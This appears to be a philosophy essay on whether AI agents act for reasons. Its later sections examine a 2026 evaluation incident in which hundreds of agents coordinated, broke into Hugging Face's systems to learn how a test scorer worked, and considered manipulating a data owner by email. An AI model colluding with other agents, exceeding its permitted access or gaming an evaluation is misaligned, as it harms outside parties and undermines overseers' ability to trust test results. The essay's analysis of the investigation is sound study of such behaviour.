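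A language agent with a memory file could in principle do all of this, but today's agents may not do it reliably. A model that changes its answer because of one unsupported sentence still falls short.

Some of Brandom's followers think that no amount of such behaviour would be enough. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), Sambrotta argues that language models only simulate assertion, even when they give reasons and retract claims. On this view, a child learns to speak among people who treat her as answerable for what she says, while a model learns which words tend to follow which. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that models produce candidate moves in the game and that people decide what those moves count for. Sambrotta also mentions philosophers who disagree, including Williams and Bayne, who compare chatbots to children just learning to talk.

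The argument from how models learn fits badly with Brandom's own theory. He sets out to describe a structure that is enough to make any practice count as giving and asking for reasons. If the dealings between the software, the manager and the caterer had that structure, it shouldn't matter that the software learned its part by predicting words. Sambrotta can reply that they lack it, because nothing the software does makes it answerable. But then we need to know what makes the manager answerable, beyond others holding her to her word and her responding as she should.

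Even if Sambrotta is right, it follows only that the software doesn't *give* reasons. Baker's dog digs where she buried her bone and never gives a reason for anything. Unless Keil is right that there are no reasons outside the practice, software could fail to meet Brandom's standard and still cancel the noodles because of the allergy.

The software also couldn't meet Brandom's standard by itself. *An I without a You?* explains that somebody has to keep score and be able to treat the speaker's moves as claims and as reasons for claims. At present, if the software promises the caterer that it will pay for the cancelled noodles and then doesn't, the caterer will complain to the manager.

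## How people and investigators explain what machines do

When the caterer complains, the manager will want to know why the software didn't pay. Perhaps the promise never went into its memory file, in which case she needs a programmer. Or perhaps the software was keeping the month's bill under a limit she had set, in which case she only has to raise the limit. Most of us would say she has to find out what the software's reason was before she can choose between these fixes.

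An objector can turn this into an argument:

1. People explain much of what machines do by citing the machines' reasons, and investigators who have to find out why a machine did some harm can't manage without such explanations.
2. If we can't explain what something does without citing its reasons, it probably has them.
3. So some machines probably act for reasons.

The second premise is close to List's view that indispensable explanations are good evidence. The evidence from practice is about the first.

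### Robots and chatbots

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) compares how people explain what robots do with how they explain what humans do. Such work suggests that people explain both in the same ways, including by citing reasons.

Researchers can learn something from how people phrase their explanations, without asking them outright whether a robot has beliefs. Someone might say that the software dropped the noodles because it *thought* a guest was allergic, or simply because a guest was allergic. The second explanation mentions no mental state, but the speaker still seems to be giving the consideration on which the software acted.

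In one experiment, 90 people saw pictures and descriptions of a person or a humanoid robot performing eight actions. They rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each action was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it. Their judgements of the robot and the person were largely similar. Another comparison found that people explain human and robot behaviour in similar ways, but agree less with one another about the robot's.

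People disagree about whether chatbots are agents at all. In a 2024 experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, cited in Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency*, people filled in a questionnaire after dealing with a chatbot. Some found it agent-like and others didn't.

It is hard to tell how literally people mean these ascriptions. Datteri (2025) points out that someone can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without thinking it really has them, and that few experiments on people and robots address this directly. People's descriptions of a robot may also have little to do with how they expect it to behave. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seeing a robot reason about other people's beliefs changed what participants said about the robot, but not how they played against it.

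People often explain what machines do by citing the machines' reasons, but not everyone does, and those who do may not believe the reasons are real.

### The bully and the circle

A more damaging reply from deniers is that people would do this anyway. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the film-makers moved slightly between exposures.

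The first 34 students only had to write down what happened. One of them described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar. Nearly all said the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted to get out of the way. The shapes had no motives, so agreement among observers is poor evidence that the motives they see are real.

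A further 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two of them still saw human actions, though their stories varied far more. In one, a man struggles with Fate while a woman and Evil keep disturbing him. Presumably nobody had planned a story for the reversed film, so these students were probably not just picking up on motives that the film-makers had put into the movements, the way an audience does at a puppet show.

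The argument from ordinary habits of speech fails because people also find motives in cardboard shapes, so their finding motives in chatbots shows very little about whether chatbots have them. Heider and Simmel studied what made their students see the film as they did, not whether the students were right.

People see motives in one another too, so they aren't always wrong when they see one. To see what the triangle lacks, suppose a viewer says that it goes into the house because it wants to catch the disc. She should then expect that it would have stayed outside if the disc had gone somewhere else. But the film always goes the same way, and in a new film the film-makers would decide what the triangle did. Her explanation fits everything she saw, but she can't use it to predict what the triangle would do in other circumstances.

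In experiments on how people think about non-human agents, participants explained harmful behaviour in more human terms than helpful behaviour, but did the opposite when predicting what the agents would do. So we should be especially careful about the motives we attribute to a machine after it has done damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators have stronger grounds than viewers of a film, because they can check records and ask what would have happened otherwise. Their best-documented case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of computer-security skills called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular method to obtain hidden data, here called the answer. The test's makers estimated that this method couldn't work in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks.

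About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The Hugging Face incident at first looked like cheating, and the news site The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that the goal was to steal solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. It called for investigations into the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

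Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the scorer (the program that marks the test) worked, not by stealing answers.

These motives are easy to confuse. Students who have got hold of the answers to an exam but have to show their working might break into the school office to find worked solutions to copy, or to find the marking scheme and see how closely anyone checks the working. They would search the same filing cabinets in either case.

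The difference affects how to prevent another break-in. If the agents wanted solutions, the obvious fix is to lock the solutions away. If they wanted to learn how to get past the scorer, locking the solutions away might not help, and it would help more to remove the impossible tasks that led them to look for a way around the scorer.

### Answers or marking scheme?

Part of the evidence comes from what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives in the chains of thought of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

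These figures are uncertain. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might seek the records of other attempts to copy a solution or to see what the scorer had accepted. Even a correct label reflects only what an agent wrote, which may not be what led it to act.

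The better evidence is what the agents already had. Within a few hours of starting to exchange messages, they had found a way to produce the answer to any of the tasks, so they did not need to steal answers. Many were confident that their own task was impossible by the permitted method, in which case there was no legitimate solution to copy. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check *how* they got the answer and would fail them for cheating. (Whether an agent can literally conclude anything is part of the dispute, but it is hard to describe the incident without such words.) If that was their problem, it made sense to look for information about the scorer.

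The agents were wrong about the check. One of the investigators says in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, that the version of the test OpenAI was using didn't include it. They could have handed in their answers on the first day and passed, but they spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. As with Othello, there was no such fact for them to respond to, so to explain what they did, we have to mention what they took to be true.

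We can set out what each motive would lead us to expect:

| Situation | If the agent wants a solution to copy | If the agent wants to learn how the scorer works |
|---|---|---|
| It is sure that no legitimate solution exists | Stays out | Joins the attack |
| It has no solution, but knows exactly how the scorer works | Joins the attack | Stays out |
| The site turns out to hold solutions but nothing about the scorer | Carries on | Gives up |

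The top row is close to what happened, but it is less clear whether the bottom row is. The attack did fade as the agents failed to find anything useful about the scorer, and one agent that had organised much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest once it found no connection between Hugging Face and the test. But many agents stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside had shut them down, so we don't know how much these failures contributed.

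Nobody has reported running the test in the middle row, which would be the most informative. We would run the same models on the same tasks, give some of them a full and accurate description of the scorer, and see whether they still went looking for it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI didn't give them access to it.

Another motive may have been to help other agents. That label applied to 21 of the 100, and some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt in order to send the others information about the scorer. Many of those agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances. One with plenty of time left hesitated, wrote that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero", and went ahead. Another, which had come up with this kind of experiment, backed out of one when it judged that its existing answer would probably pass.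 This is what we'd expect of agents that put their own success first and the others' second, but there are only a handful of cases.

A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This fits the agent that backed out better than the ones that went ahead, since an agent that cared only about its own task would have no reason to help anybody once that task was hopeless. Trying hard to complete a task is also a motive, so someone who prefers this explanation to METR's disagrees only about which motive the agents had.

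### What training rewarded

Those who deny that machines act for reasons can treat "motivated by" as shorthand. Developers train agents like these by rewarding success, so the agents do the kinds of things that led to success in training. On this view, saying that the agents wanted to understand the scorer just means that training had strengthened a habit of finding out how tests are marked.

Some evidence supports this. Cotra says that training had made the agents very persistent, even on tasks that looked impossible. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took on one another's requests so quickly. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose, since their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that.

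But explaining where a motive came from doesn't rule out the motive, as we saw with the manager's concern for her guests. Training is a structuring cause, like the lunch software's programming. It may explain why the agents were disposed to look for information about the scorer, but we still have to ask what their purpose was in looking for it.

The reply is much stronger when the agent acts only from habit. Suppose an agent looks for marking schemes whenever it takes a test, even when it can easily solve the task by the permitted method, and even when it knows that nobody will mark its work. Then it isn't looking for them in order to pass, and is more like a smoke detector that goes off in an empty house. Its training history explains the behaviour better than any motive does.

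As with the guest's safety, we can test whether a motive explains an action by changing what the action would achieve. But the change has to be one that training didn't already cover. If an agent has practised on thousands of tests, some marked and some not, training may have given it a separate habit for each kind, and then explanations by motive and by habit predict the same thing. We have reason to accept a motive explanation when it correctly predicts what the agent will do in conditions unlike those of its training, where the record of what was rewarded predicts something else or nothing.

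Someone who denies that machines act for reasons can always reply that training must have produced a subtler habit of looking for marking schemes only when they would help the agent pass. But then, like the defender of the imitation hypothesis, they are giving the objector's explanation and adding a claim about where the behaviour came from.

METR's proposals, as The Decoder describes them, include running the models again in similar situations, which could show whether the motive explanation predicts anything new. They also include removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. If it does, we will have learned what caused the agents to become like this, but not whether they acquired a motive or a bundle of habits. Finding out which of the manager's parents taught her to share wouldn't tell us this about her either.

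The motive explanation accounts for behavior that the fact of reward alone doesn't. If we knew only that training had rewarded these agents for passing tests, we'd expect agents with correct answers to hand them in. To explain why so many kept working instead, we have to add that they expected the scorer to fail them. However, the investigators knew what had happened before they settled on an explanation, and it is much easier to find a motive that fits past behavior than one that predicts new behavior. Until somebody runs the models again with different information about the scorer, METR's finding is a well-supported hypothesis about this incident.

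### Usefulness and truth

Even if somebody does run them again and the motive explanation predicts the results, a denier can still say that a useful explanation needn't be true. Sailors can find their way at night by imagining that the stars are fixed to a turning sphere, even though no such sphere exists.

The sphere works for sailors because they use it for only one kind of problem. It wouldn't help anyone work out how long a spacecraft would take to reach a particular star. So the reply is good when an explanation works only for the cases people designed it for, and it gets weaker each time the explanation succeeds in a new kind of case. Success in new cases is also the test a motive has to pass to be preferred to an explanation from training.

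Ascribing motives to machines can also be useful for reasons other than prediction. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies may benefit if the public sees AI systems as agents, because some of the blame then moves from the company to the system. That is a reason to ask who is offering the explanation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and suggested other changes.

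Timaite and Castelle go further. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, not a property a system has, and that the same system can count as an agent for one observer and not for another. If so, the objector and the denier are both mistaken, because each thinks their dispute is over a fact about the machine.

The view that a motive is only what observers attribute is hard to reconcile with what the investigators did. The early account of the break-in attributed one motive to the agents, and Wijk and colleagues gave more weight to another because the agents already had the answers. On that view, this evidence could not have counted against the first attribution. Timaite and Castelle might reply that the investigators replaced one attribution with another and persuaded people to accept it. But if people were persuaded, it was because of what the agents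 had and what the agents did next.

A denier who thinks that acting for a reason requires recognition or consciousness can accept all of this. He can agree that the agents were after information about the scorer, in the sense that matters for predicting and preventing break-ins, and still deny that they took anything to count in favour of breaking in. Some of the messages make that denial harder to defend. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private data set. Another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent seems to have dropped the idea. Such objections rarely stopped the agents, but this one apparently did, and the obvious explanation is that the agent was persuaded it shouldn't send the email. We could test this explanation by putting the same agent in the same position and having the other agent object on some irrelevant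 ground, or veto the email without giving a reason.
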